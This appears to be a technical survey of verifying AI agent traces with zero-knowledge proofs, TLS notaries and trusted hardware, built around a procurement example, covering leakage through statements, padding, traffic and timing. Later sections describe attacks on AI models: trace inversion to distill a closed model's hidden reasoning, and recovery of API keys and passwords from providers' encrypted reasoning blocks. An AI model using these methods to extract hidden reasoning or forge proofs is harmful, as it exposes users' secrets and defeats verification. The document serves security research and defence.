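Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade to test the whole framework. This agent fetches prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket, gets a decision from Claude Haiku 4.5, and trades on a decentralised exchange. It attaches a proof to every trade, and anyone can check that proof against the AID.

VeriTrade uses a web proof for the model call, which contains an access key and possibly a proprietary prompt. For the market data it uses a proxy inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement of what it ran. The proxy relays each request and attests to the response. It reads everything it relays, which doesn't matter for public prices. It adds at most about 20% to the time of a call. A decision took 5.8 seconds with a web proof for the model call and 4.2 seconds with a proxy instead. The purchasing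 company would need web proofs for its tools too, or a proxy it trusts with A's quote.

VET doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent, so a host can present an old one as new. For example, the purchasing company could show a quote that A gave last year. Grigor and colleagues propose adding cryptographic timestamps or public random values.

### BAID: linking the turns together

BAID, the system described in *Binding Agent ID*, uses the recursion that VET leaves out. At each turn, the operator proves that the agent's committed program correctly processed the user's message, the model's reply and any tool results. The program that makes this proof also verifies the previous turn's proof, so the operator can't make a proof for a turn that follows an invalid one. The verifier checks only the last proof, which establishes that all the turns are valid and in order.

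On an Apple M1 computer, the program took under 20 milliseconds per turn to run and 38 to 40 seconds to prove. The paper specifies constant-size proofs of 150 to 250 kilobytes, but the measured proofs grew from 737 kilobytes for the first turn to 1,236 for the third. At that rate, the proof for a 20-turn run would be about 5.5 megabytes.

BAID's recursion doesn't yet hide segments in the way Grigor and colleagues have in mind. The public part of each statement contains the previous turn's proof and output, so to hide a turn, an operator would have to move its proof and output into the witness.

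BAID also has a weakness in how it authenticates outside data. Its program checks the server's certificate, derives the session keys, decrypts the response and verifies the authentication tag. But the design names no notary, and the agent's side has the complete session keys. The server signs only the opening of a TLS connection, not the messages that follow. An operator could therefore open a real connection to A's server, encrypt an invented quote with the session keys, compute a correct tag, and prove that all the checks pass. The paper argues that forging a transcript would require breaking TLS, but that is true only for an outsider.

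### The source-integrity gap

Gopalakrishna calls the difference between a committed value and the value in the original records the "source-integrity gap", and considers it a bigger obstacle than the time needed for the proofs, which is only milliseconds. In the paper's case study, a trading agent proves that a client's order of \$7.35 million is below a limit of \$10 million without revealing the amount. In tests, the system rejected all altered proofs, proofs replayed for other orders, and 2,000 attempted forgeries. But an agent with an order of \$12.5 million could commit to the number 7.35 million and correctly prove that this number is below the limit.

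The most direct remedy is for the source to authenticate the value. It can run the prover next to its own database and sign the commitment, so the agent never sees the value. Or it can send the agent the value with a signature, which the agent then uses in its proof.

Gopalakrishna describes a construction with a TEE for verifiers who want to know which program read the value. A program inside the TEE reads the value from the source and commits to it, and the hardware signs an attestation that identifies the program. The attestation contains a hash of the commitment, the predicate and a random number for this request. The proof's challenge depends on a hash of the attestation. An operator therefore can't combine an attestation from one run with a proof from another.

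Gopalakrishna tested this only with a mock attestation authority whose secret key anyone can derive. The tests show that the checks work together but provide no evidence of security on real hardware. The TEE also has no network connection of its own and receives all data through the operator's computer, so the operator could tamper with the input. To prevent this, the attested program would have to run the TLS connection to the source inside the TEE and have the means of recognising the source built in. Gopalakrishna specifies this design but hasn't measured it.

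If A is willing to sign its quotes, the purchasing company has a simpler option that does not require a notary. It can prove that it knows a quote for this part, signed by A, with a price below 905.

None of these methods shows that the source told the truth. If a server sends false data, the resulting transcript is "technically valid but semantically wrong", according to IPTF, an Ethereum Foundation task force on institutional privacy. This is a minor problem for a price, because a quote is simply what A offers. B's main worry would be that A signed a lower quote later as a favour to the company, which a timestamp would expose. The problem is serious in CCTI's example, where a supplier's signature on a low emissions figure shows only that the supplier reported that figure.

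### When the check needs an outside judge

A person has to judge whether the agent's reasoning was fair to B, as no server holds the answer. Chiesa and colleagues study checks of this kind, such as a physician judging whether medical records support a conclusion, or a laboratory testing whether a molecule has the properties its designer claims.

A physician or laboratory can be modelled as an oracle, a function $f$ that anyone can query but that no program can compute by itself. The prover claims that there is a secret $w$ with $D^f(x,w)=1$, where $x$ is the public conclusion and $D$ is a program that checks $w$ by querying $f$. The classical theorem that every NP problem has a zero-knowledge proof doesn't cover this claim, because it assumes that the checking program runs without querying an oracle. Chiesa and colleagues prove that the theorem can't be extended to all oracles, even if the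 prover and verifier may run for much longer than $D$.

#### A table of random bits

The proof uses an artificial oracle, a fixed table of random bits with $2^m$ rows and $m$ columns. Anyone can look up any bit by its row and column. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the secret $w$ is that row's label.

The table simplifies the laboratory example. Each row's label is a molecule's structure, each column is a test, and a zero means the molecule passed. Ordering a test requires submitting the molecule, which reveals its structure.

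Any given row is all zeros with probability $2^{-m}$, so searching for such a row is infeasible when $m$ is large. About 37% of tables don't contain one.

#### The cheating prover

Suppose a protocol let an honest prover convince the verifier without revealing the label. A cheating prover could pick a random row, run the honest prover's program on it, and replace the oracle's answer with a zero whenever the program queried that row. The following example uses $m=2$ and row 10.

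| Row label | Real table | Table the program sees |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 01 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 10 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 11 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The real table has no row of zeros, so the claim is false and the verifier should reject. If the real table matched the right-hand column, the claim would be true and the verifier should accept. The prover's program sends the same messages in both cases, and the two tables differ only in row 10. The verifier can therefore reach different decisions only if it queries the oracle about row 10, which requires the row's label. With four rows it could query them all, but with $2^{128}$ rows it must get the label from the prover.

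Chiesa and colleagues turn this into an inequality. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the verifier rejects an honest prover, $\beta$ the probability that it accepts a cheating one, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that someone with the verifier's view of the exchange can recover a valid label. Then, for large $m$,

$$\alpha+\beta+\varepsilon\ \ge\ \left(1-2^{-m}\right)^{2^m}>0.36.$$

If the protocol almost never makes a mistake, the secret leaks at least 36% of the time. The result therefore rules out both zero-knowledge protocols and protocols that may leak part of the secret as long as nobody can recover all of it.

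Debate, in which a second AI system argues against the first, doesn't help. If the opponent has the secret, it can pass the secret to the verifier. If it doesn't, the verifier could run the opponent's program itself, so the situation is the same as with a single prover.

The theorem shows that no method works for all oracles, but a table of independent random bits is an extreme case, and some checks involving an expert may not leak. Some questions to an expert contain nothing secret, but B's question contains secret text because B needs the text of step 6 to ask an expert about it.

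#### Signed answers

The impossibility depends on the verifier having to query the oracle to know that an answer is genuine. If the oracle signs its answers, the verifier no longer has to ask. For a question $q$, the signed oracle returns

$$\hat f(q)=(a,\sigma),\qquad \sigma=\mathrm{Sign}(\mathsf{sk},(q,a)),$$

where $a$ is the answer and $\mathsf{sk}$ is the oracle's secret signing key. The signature has to cover the question as well as the answer, or the prover could attach a favourable answer to a different question.

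The prover runs $D$, collects the questions, answers and signatures, and keeps them secret. It then proves in zero knowledge that it knows $w$ and a list of validly signed answers that together make $D$ accept. An ordinary program can check these conditions without the oracle, so standard zero-knowledge proofs apply. The prover would have to forge a signature to prove a false claim. The proof is short, and the verifier needs only the oracle's public key from the oracle.

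The physician or laboratory that signs the answers still sees every question, including any secret data in it. Chiesa and colleagues assume that this signer keeps the questions private and signs only correct answers. For web services, a TLS notary partly avoids this exposure. The server still sees the question, but the notary that signs for the exchange does not.

#### A person judging hidden reasoning

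B and the purchasing company could use signed answers to settle whether steps 3 and 6 were fair. They would agree on a procurement expert in the tender documents. After the company publishes the root, the expert would receive the text and salts of the two steps, check that the steps belong under the root, and read them. The expert would then sign the question, the two leaf hashes and the verdict.

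In this simple case, B can check the signature and the position of the two hashes itself, and the salts keep the text hidden, so B doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. A proof is useful when the answers should stay hidden too. For example, five experts could each score the reasoning, and the company could prove that the average was at least 7 out of 10 without revealing any individual score.

The company must trust the expert with its reasoning and A's price, and B must accept the expert's judgement. People are less consistent than the oracle in the theorem, which always gives the same answer to the same question. A company could consult ten experts and show B only the favourable verdict, so the parties should name the expert in advance and B should receive every verdict.

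If the company won't let an outsider read the steps, it could use a language model as the judge. Chiesa and colleagues point out that when the oracle is a model, trusted hardware can run it and sign the answers. No person would then read the hidden text, but B would have to accept the model's mistakes and trust the hardware's maker.

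## What the statement, the trace's shape and repeated proofs reveal

Suppose the purchasing company salts every leaf, gets A's signature on the quote and gives B a sound zero-knowledge proof that the price is below 905. B can still learn more about the hidden steps than the company meant to reveal.

### The leakage function

Cryptographers describe what a scheme gives away with a leakage function $\mathcal{L}$. It takes the full trace $\tau$ and returns everything about it that the scheme lets the verifier compute. The scheme leaks no more than this if a simulator that receives only $\mathcal{L}(\tau)$ can imitate what B sees:

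$$\mathrm{View}_B(\tau)\approx\mathrm{Sim}(\mathcal{L}(\tau)).$$

In the purchasing case, $\mathcal{L}(\tau)$ contains the number of steps, the positions and texts of steps 1, 5 and 8, the fact that A quoted less than 905, and the size of the circuit. It doesn't contain the hashes of the hidden steps, because the salts make them look random and the simulator can use random values instead.

A short list doesn't guarantee privacy, because B can combine it with other knowledge. *An Efficiently Searchable Encrypted Data Structure for Range Queries* (2017) describes an encrypted data structure that a simulator can imitate from only its length and a public key. An attacker may still be able to guess its contents. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), which is about proofs that a secret system obeys a public specification, points out that in the extreme case where only one system fits the specification,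 anyone can in principle reconstruct it, whatever the proof hides.

The table lists what a typical scheme for agent traces gives away and how an operator could hide it.

| What B can observe | How to hide it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Add dummy steps up to a fixed total | A salt and a hash per dummy, and longer proofs about the whole trace |
| Positions of hidden steps | Show a revealed step's text and prove that it is somewhere in the tree | For 200 bytes of text, about 2,000 constraints with Poseidon or 270,000 with SHA-256 |
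| Token counts | Use one maximum length for all traces | Every proof takes as long as the longest |
| Names of tools | Prove that every call is on an allowed list | A short equation per call, and B still sees the list |
| Model identity | Prove that the model is one of several approved ones | Possibly as much work as for the largest of them |
| Proof size | Use a circuit of fixed size, or wrap the proof in a second one | Padding, or the extra proof |
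| Proving time | Send every proof after the same delay | Waiting for the slowest case |
| Truth of the predicate | Impossible, since this is what B asked for | None |

### Padding to a fixed shape

Padding an inference proof can take a lot of work, unlike padding a Merkle tree, which takes very little. If the company padded every trace to 20,000 tokens to hide its length, Sable would take almost six times as long to prove the purchasing trace, which fits into 4,096 tokens.

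*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in a different setting. Its system proves that a logical formula has no solution while hiding the derivation that shows it. A derivation consists of chains of steps, and proving the chains as they are would reveal each chain's length. The original system, ZKUNSAT, avoids this by splitting all chains into single steps, which uses a lot of memory. The new system instead pads short chains and splits long ones so that each has $k$ steps. The verifier then learns the number of chains, the value of $k$ and a limit on the size of the intermediate formulas.

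With $k=16$, their system certified 357 of 510 formulas within the time and memory limits, compared with 220 for the original. With $k=32$, the extra padding caused 50 runs to time out, and the number certified fell to 339.

The operator has to choose $k$ before it looks at the derivation, because the value that minimises memory and then running time is the length of the longest chain, and choosing it reveals that length. Similarly, if the purchasing company set its circuit's limit at 510 tokens because its longest step had 510, B could learn the length of that step from the circuit. The tender documents should therefore set the limit.

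Proof size can depend on similar choices. In Gopalakrishna's measurements, a Bulletproofs range proof took 480 bytes for 8-bit numbers and 608 for 32-bit ones. If a company used the smallest range that fit each price, the proof's size would reveal whether the price was below 256. Using 32 bits for every price avoids this and takes about 4 milliseconds longer.

Some systems keep proof size constant but still leak information in other ways. In Wang's tests of NanoZK, the proof for one part of a model layer was 2,016 bytes at every width, but proving time rose from 4.8 seconds for the narrowest to 6.3 for the widest. RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model*, the documentation for a zero-knowledge virtual machine, warns that the system's basic proofs leak how long the program ran. Passing them through a second prover removes this information. The document also warns that RISC Zero has not yet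 written a mathematical proof that its system is zero-knowledge.

### Finding A's price with ten proofs

The proof that A quoted less than 905 leaves 905 possible whole-number prices, from 0 to 904. If B can ask for more proofs and choose each threshold after seeing the previous answer, it can halve the range with each proof.

| Is A's quote below... | Answer | Prices still possible |
|---|---|---|
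| 453? | No | 453 to 904 |
| 679? | No | 679 to 904 |
| 792? | No | 792 to 904 |
| 849? | Yes | 792 to 848 |
| 821? | No | 821 to 848 |
| 835? | No | 835 to 848 |
| 842? | Yes | 835 to 841 |
| 839? | No | 839 to 841 |
| 841? | Yes | 839 or 840 |
| 840? | No | 840 |

Ten questions are always enough because $2^{10}=1{,}024$ is more than 905. When the answer is no, the company can prove that the quote is at least the threshold. If it refuses to answer instead, B learns the same thing, provided the company normally answers whenever it can. Making all ten proofs with Bulletproofs would take roughly a tenth of a second.

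Even if each of these proofs is perfectly zero-knowledge, the ten statements, from "at least 453" to "at least 840", together determine the price. A simulator can fake all ten proofs without knowing the price, but it receives the statements as input, and zero knowledge doesn't hide those.

The company could limit the number of questions. If B halved the range with each question, it would still have about 113 candidates after three. A limit protects less against a verifier with a good guess. If B suspects that A quoted 840, it can confirm this with two questions, one about 841 and one about 840. The limit also has to cover all verifiers' questions about the price together, because four suppliers with three questions each could pool their answers.

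A fixed list of statements is safer. Ten thresholds chosen in advance divide the range into at most eleven bands, each about 82 wide if the thresholds are evenly spaced. The purchasing company needs only one statement per losing bidder, that the winner quoted less. But B still sets the threshold in that statement through its own quote. If A charges the same price every month, B can search for it with a series of bids, even without proofs, because it can see who wins.

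Repeated proofs can expose a trace's shape in the same way. Karthikeyan and colleagues warn against proving the same derivation with several values of $k$, and show that running every possible value reveals how many chains there are of each length. Suppose the verifier knows that a derivation has two chains with six steps in total. It sees the following numbers of padded chains:

| Original lengths | With $k=2$ | With $k=3$ |
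|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 3 | 4 | 2 |

A count of 4 with $k=2$ leaves two possibilities, and so does a count of 3 with $k=3$, but anyone who has both counts can always work out the lengths. An operator should therefore pad a trace once and use the padded version for every verifier.

### Comparing notes and linking runs

Two verifiers can also combine disclosures that are harmless on their own. Suppose step 7, the budget check, has a separate leaf for each field. The company shows B the ceiling of 1,000 and shows an auditor that 160 remained after the order. Neither has seen A's price, but together they can calculate it as 1,000 − 160 = 840.

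The company can't stop them from talking, so before each disclosure it should work out what one person could infer from everything it has shown anyone so far. Here it could prove to the auditor that the remaining budget was not negative, without revealing the amount. Together with the ceiling, this shows only that A quoted at most 1,000, which B already knows.

Verifiers who compare their records can link runs more easily when those records share a value. If a salt is reused, any step whose text stays the same, such as the system prompt, produces the same value each time. A commitment to a model's weights also links runs, because a provider may use the same commitment for millions of requests.

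Reusing the random number $r$ in Pedersen commitments to prices, $vG+rH$, can reveal the difference between the prices as well as link the commitments. Suppose A quotes 840 one month and 825 the next, and the company uses the same $r$ to commit to both. Subtracting the second commitment from the first cancels $rH$ and leaves $15G$. B can then try small multiples of $G$ until one matches, and learn that A cut its price by 15.

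In their tests of a language model operating a proof system, Shanto and Ramanan used a constant default value for the nonce. This number is meant to make each commitment unique, and they recommend a fresh one per request in real use. Their design also sends data hashes, job numbers and the names of statistical tests through the language model. These show which analyses a user ran, even though the proofs hide the clinical data.

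BBS proofs cannot be linked to one another by their cryptographic values. But the IRTF notes that this protects only a prover that reveals no other identifying information, such as its IP address. The timing and number of proofs can also reveal information. In Gopalakrishna's example, a burst of checks against a trading limit reveals that someone is trading.

### Length of the hidden reasoning

Suppose B learns that the agent spent 4,000 tokens on step 6, where it compared 840 with 905. That is a lot for such a simple task, so B might suspect the agent had considered something else. To judge this, B needs to know roughly how long the reasoning should have been.

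Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, built PALACE, which estimates the length of hidden reasoning from a question and its answer. They trained small language models on questions, answers and genuine reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a related model. Like CoIn, PALACE is meant to catch providers that overcharge for hidden tokens. Its best versions came within 33% of the true length for 88% of general questions, 65% of coding tasks, 64% of mathematics problems and 60% of medical questions.

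The result for general questions is less impressive than it looks. About three fifths of those traces had between 500 and 1,100 tokens, so always guessing 750 would have been right for roughly half of them. Mathematics is a better test because the lengths vary much more. About a fifth of the traces had under 2,000 tokens, and another fifth had over 10,000. A simple model given only the lengths of the question and answer was right for 27% of the mathematics problems.

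Hiding a trace's length therefore gives limited protection, because B may be able to estimate the length from the visible text. If the company publishes the length, B mainly learns how far off that estimate was. But PALACE needs examples of the model's genuine reasoning, which the provider would have to release. If the model is open-weight, B could generate them itself.

### Traffic and proving time

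Someone watching the network can measure a trace while the agent is writing it. Model services usually stream their replies in small packets, and encryption hides their contents but not their size or timing. In a TLS transcript proof, the notary takes part in every connection, so it can easily record both.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether such an observer could pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated ones, using encrypted traffic from 28 commercial models. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target questions it finds with how rarely it raises a false alarm.

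Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, extended this work to teams of agents. From packet sizes and timing, their classifier identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing about 86% of the time. With all size information removed, it was still right for 54% to 59% of runs, compared with 10% for random guessing. Padding packets is therefore not enough to hide what agents are doing, because the timing of their calls also reveals information about the task. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) also finds that the order and delays of an agent's tool calls leave recognisable patterns.

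These tests were easier than a real attack. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier chose from a known list of tasks, and every agent ran the same small model on a local server. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when they trained the classifier on teams organised one way and tested it on teams organised another way.

The usual defences help only somewhat. McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random text to packets, sending tokens in groups of five and injecting fake packets. For GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect, each method lowered the classifier's score by less than five percentage points. Grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models they tried it on. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

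The purchasing agent could also request each reply in one piece, since nobody is waiting to read its reasoning word by word. An observer would then see little more than the reply's total size and duration. In a related test with single users, Pouryousef and colleagues tried to identify which of six types of question had been asked. They were right 67% of the time using the full pattern of the reply, but only 37% of the time using its total volume.

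Generating a proof can also leak information. Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson, in *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions*, found that proving time in the cryptocurrency Zcash depended on the secret transaction amount. Anyone able to measure that time could learn about the amount, even though the proof itself was zero-knowledge. The purchasing company can prevent B from timing its prover by making the proofs in advance or sending them on a fixed schedule.

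A program running on the same processor as the prover can observe much more than the total time. In *ZKCache*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) inferred the structure of a secret neural network by measuring how the prover used the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. For one of the two image-recognition networks tested, they recovered the exact arrangement of layers and connections in 83% of trials. The attack doesn't recover weights or inputs, so it wouldn't expose A's price. It matters more to an operator that generates proofs on a shared cloud server and wants to hide which model it uses. A defence that made different layers look alike increased total running time by 53%.

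### The decision to hide

B can also draw conclusions from what the company chooses to hide. Suppose an expert has scored the fairness of the agent's reasoning from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, and the company may show B the signed score or keep it secret.

If B assumed an average score of 5.5 whenever the company stayed silent, a company with a score of 6 or more would show it. Silence would then mean a score from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so a company with a 4 or 5 would also do better by showing it. By the same argument, a company with a 3 would show its score next, and then a company with a 2. Only a company with a score of 1 would stay silent, so B is right to assume that a silent company has the lowest score.

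The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It depends on several conditions that may not hold for agent traces.

B has to know that the company has the information. If the agent's software sometimes fails to record the reasoning, an honest company may have nothing to show, and a dishonest one can pretend that its agent's reasoning wasn't recorded either. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985.

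Disclosure also has to do the company no harm. Suppose showing the score means showing the reasoning behind it, which contains A's price, and the company considers this as bad as losing two points. Companies with scores of 6 or more still disclose, but those with 5 or less stay silent. B can then infer only that a silent company's score is from 1 to 5. Robert Verrecchia described this effect in 1983.

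Finally, B has to be sceptical enough. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), people who received no information tended to assume the hidden facts were better than they were.

Zero-knowledge proofs make disclosure easier, which makes silence more suspicious. Without them, the company could say that answering B's complaint would betray A's confidence. That excuse is much less convincing once the company can prove in milliseconds that A quoted less, without showing the quote. The company may still have good reasons to refuse other proofs, for example if a bias detector has wrongly flagged its agent's reasoning.

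A redaction rule fixed in advance makes hiding less informative. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that the reasoning in step 6 is unfair. If the company decides case by case, it might always hide unfair reasoning and hide fair reasoning 30% of the time. When B finds the step hidden, the chance that it is unfair rises to

$$\frac{0.1\times 1}{0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.3}\approx 27\%.$$

If the tender documents require the company to hide step 6 in every case, the chance stays at 10%.

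The rule for hiding steps shouldn't depend on what a step contains. Under the rule "hide every step that mentions a rebate", a hidden step would reveal to B that the agent had discussed one. A rule based on the type of step, such as "hide all reasoning and all quotes from other suppliers", avoids this. Likewise, if the company must prove the same list of statements after every tender, B can't infer anything from which ones it offers, though a missing proof will still suggest that the statement is false.

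## Working out hidden text from the revealed text

If the redaction rule never depends on what a step contains, B learns nothing from which steps are hidden. But B can still learn about the hidden steps by reading the visible ones.

Zero-knowledge proofs can't prevent readers from inferring hidden text from the revealed steps, because those steps are part of the statement, which a proof doesn't hide. In the purchasing example, step 1 is an instruction to buy from whichever supplier quotes less, step 5 shows B's quote of 905, and step 8 shows an order placed with A. If B assumes that the agent followed its instruction, B can conclude, before seeing any proof, that A quoted less than 905.

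### Estimating the probability of a hidden text

Let $e$ be the earlier text that B knows, $l$ the revealed text that comes later, and $h$ a guess at the hidden text in between. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(h\mid e,l)\ \propto\ P(h\mid e)\times P(l\mid e,h).$$

The first factor is how likely the guess was before B read the later text. The second is how likely the later text would be if the guess were right. A language model can calculate both because it gives every token a probability based on the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a passage. For a tool result such as A's quote, B may prefer to base the first factor on its own knowledge of the market.

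Suppose B thinks A quoted 700, 840 or 895, and the company reveals one sentence of step 6: "The quotes are close, but A's is lower." The chances in the third column are invented. Real chances for an exact sentence would be much smaller, but only their ratios matter.

| A's price | B's estimate beforehand | Chance that the model writes this sentence | B's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 10% | 2% | 1% |
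| 840 | 45% | 10% | 14% |
| 895 | 45% | 60% | 85% |

B is now fairly confident of 895, which is wrong. Vague text often only improves the verifier's guess, and it sometimes misleads the verifier.

Revealing exact text can remove almost all doubt about a hidden value. If the company had revealed the sentence "A saves 65 against B's quote", B could subtract 65 from 905 and get 840. The model would almost never write that sentence after any other price, so the second factor is close to zero for every other guess. A zero-knowledge proof about step 4 would still be valid and hide the price, but B would already know the price from the sentence.

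B can detect such clues automatically by having an open-weight model score the revealed sentence once for each of the 905 possible prices. This would take at most a few minutes on one graphics card. The scores are less accurate when B doesn't know the system prompt or the planning step, because it has to guess them or leave them out.

### Running the same model again

B can do better if it can run the model that wrote the trace. Suppose the purchasing company used an open-weight model with greedy decoding and published its system prompt. B then has everything the model read before it wrote step 3, so it can run the model and reproduce the planning text word for word. Salts and proofs don't prevent this, because B never needs the company's copy. Inference proofs even make this easier, because they require whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result on every machine.

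B can't recompute step 6 directly, because the model first read A's quote, a private tool result containing a price that B doesn't know. But if B knows how such quotes are worded, it can run the model once for each possible price and get at most 905 versions of step 6, one of which is genuine. The hidden reasoning then contains less than ten bits of secret information, however long it is. If the company also opens a later passage that the model wrote, B can discard every version that doesn't lead to exactly that passage.

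A secret system prompt gives more protection if it is long and specific to the company, but little if it is the default prompt of a public agent framework. The prompt can stay secret if an independent expert checks it on B's behalf.

If the model samples randomly, B also needs the seed to reproduce the hidden text. Even if the model chooses between two equally likely words only once every five tokens, a 500-token step has $2^{100}$ possible wordings. B can't find the real one, but it can generate a hundred typical versions and see what they have in common. A secret seed therefore protects the wording of the reasoning much better than its meaning.

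But in Solberg's Sable, the seed comes from a random number that the client sends. If B is that client, it may be able to repeat the run. To avoid this, the company could commit to a secret number of its own before the tender opens, and use a hash of both numbers as the seed. The company then couldn't change the seed to suit itself, and B couldn't calculate the seed. The inference proof would have to show that the company used this seed, without revealing the seed itself.

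### Trace inversion

A verifier who can't run the original model can train another one to imitate its reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, call this trace inversion. They consider an attacker who wants to distill a commercial model that shows only its answers and perhaps short summaries of its reasoning.

1. The attacker puts 10,000 public questions, mostly of the kind found in mathematics, science and programming, to an open model that shows its full reasoning. Another model condenses each trace into a summary like those of the target.
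2. The attacker trains an inversion model to write the full trace from the question, the answer and the summary. A separate version works without summaries.
3. The attacker puts 10,000 different questions to the target and has the inversion model write a trace for each answer.
4. The attacker trains a student model on these synthetic traces and the target's answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the accuracy of their method on DeepSeek-R1, because its true traces are public. They trained the inversion model on traces from a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their main measure was token-overlap F1, which combines the share of synthetic tokens that occur in the true trace with the share of true tokens that occur in the synthetic one. The synthetic traces scored 52.76 out of 100 with summaries and 49.01 without.

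Two texts about the same mathematics problem share many words, so these scores don't mean that the attack recovered half of the reasoning. A model prompted to write the trace without special training scored 35 to 38. For pairs of consecutive words, the overlap fell to about 30 with summaries and 22 without. The weak model had also learned to reason from R1's outputs, so its style probably resembled R1's more than an unrelated model's would.

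#### What the students learned

Zhang and colleagues consider the students' performance more important than the overlap. The table gives the share of problems that one student, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved in MATH500 and JEEBench. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance examination.

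| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Synthetic traces, without summaries | 66.4% | 29.7% |
| Synthetic traces, with summaries | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| R1's true traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |

The synthetic traces were clearly better training material than anything else available to the attacker, but the student hardly improved in mathematics compared with no extra training. On JEEBench, it gained 8 percentage points with summaries, about half the gain from the true traces, but only 1.4 points without summaries. Withholding the summary therefore mattered more than the overlap scores suggest.

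The attack also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model that hides its reasoning. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost \$173.28. With an inversion model trained on the weak model's traces, the same student reached 73.2% on MATH500 and 31.6% on JEEBench. An inversion model trained on R1's traces raised these scores to 76.0% and 43.7%. The student also reached 43.7% on JEEBench when it trained directly on R1's traces, so the attack is most useful when the target is much stronger than any model that shows its reasoning.

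Zhang and colleagues point out that making the hidden reasoning harder to imitate wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't use that reasoning. So a model developer worried about distillation can't rely only on hiding the reasoning, with or without zero-knowledge proofs.

#### A useful imitation is not the actual secret

These results are less alarming for an operator with a confidential price. In a mathematics problem, the question and answer largely determine what a sensible solution looks like, but nothing in steps 1, 5 and 8 determines whether A quoted 840 or 870. An inversion model would produce a fluent comparison of two quotes, but its figure for A's price would be a guess.

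A student's performance also shows little about the accuracy of the synthetic traces it was trained on. When Zhang and colleagues trained the inversion model on R1's own traces and gave it no summaries, the student trained on the synthetic traces reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 72.2% for the true traces. They attribute this to the backtracking and dead ends in R1's traces, which the synthetic traces leave out. But an auditor may be looking for those passages, such as one where the agent considered a rebate and dropped the idea.

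*RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Its system needs no trained inversion model. It gives an ordinary language model the question and the target's final answer, and asks for a first-person account of how someone might have reached that answer. A second model then removes signs that the account is a reconstruction. The paper says exact recovery is "neither required nor claimed".

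RECAST reports a complete run on a single mathematics problem with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which produced a trace of 1,297 tokens. It also reports successful examples with GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3, but doesn't measure whether the traces resembled the real reasoning or helped a student. The paper shows that anyone can easily produce plausible reasoning for a closed model, but provides no evidence that this reveals what the model actually wrote.

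The two kinds of recovery therefore need different tests. A model developer should measure how much a student model improves after training on the disclosed material, and the purchasing company should measure how well an attacker can guess A's price.

### Encrypted reasoning that outsiders could read

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., August 2026) showed that outsiders without access to the computers or keys of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could read the encrypted copies of hidden reasoning that these companies send to their customers.

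Developers often publish logs of their agents' sessions, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues recovered the 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials that Schneier's article mentions from 315,320 public blocks, or about one item for every 570 blocks. The items from genuine user sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Some developers had removed private data from the visible text but couldn't see that the encrypted text contained it too. Some of the data had never appeared in what the user typed.

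Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to compare with the decoded ones, so they checked length instead. For 120 programming problems, the length of the decoded reasoning mostly matched the number of reasoning tokens the providers had reported.

#### How the providers responded

The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) had described the underlying weakness in May, in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Green found that a provider's systems accepted encrypted blocks from other sessions and other customers' accounts, and concluded that each provider probably used one key for all its customers. According to Green, OpenAI called the report unreproducible, and Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation.

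The providers took more effective action after Panfilov and colleagues sent them the full attack. All of them acknowledged the report, and by August 2026 their changes had stopped the attacks, so the published results could no longer be reproduced. Wang and colleagues also tried this attack and two others on Claude Sonnet 5.5 through a standard chat interface. They recovered no reasoning, but that interface doesn't return encrypted blocks.

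The changes don't remove the hidden text from logs that are already public. Panfilov and colleagues argue that encrypted reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden", because the provider's model has to read it to continue the conversation. Anyone who can get the model to repeat what it read can bypass the encryption. They advise developers to remove all reasoning blocks from a log before publishing it if the agent has seen anything private.

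#### Why a salted commitment is safer to publish

An encrypted block contains the whole hidden text. Anyone who obtains the key, or finds a system that will decrypt blocks for them, can read all of it, even in blocks they downloaded years earlier. One key may also protect the data of many customers.

A salted hash is 32 bytes whether it commits to a price or to a 500-token step, and no key turns it back into text. If the salt leaks, B can test guesses against the hash. B could find A's price this way if it knew how the quote was worded, but it couldn't recover a long passage of reasoning unless it could guess every word. Since every step has its own salt, one leaked salt lets B test guesses for only that step.

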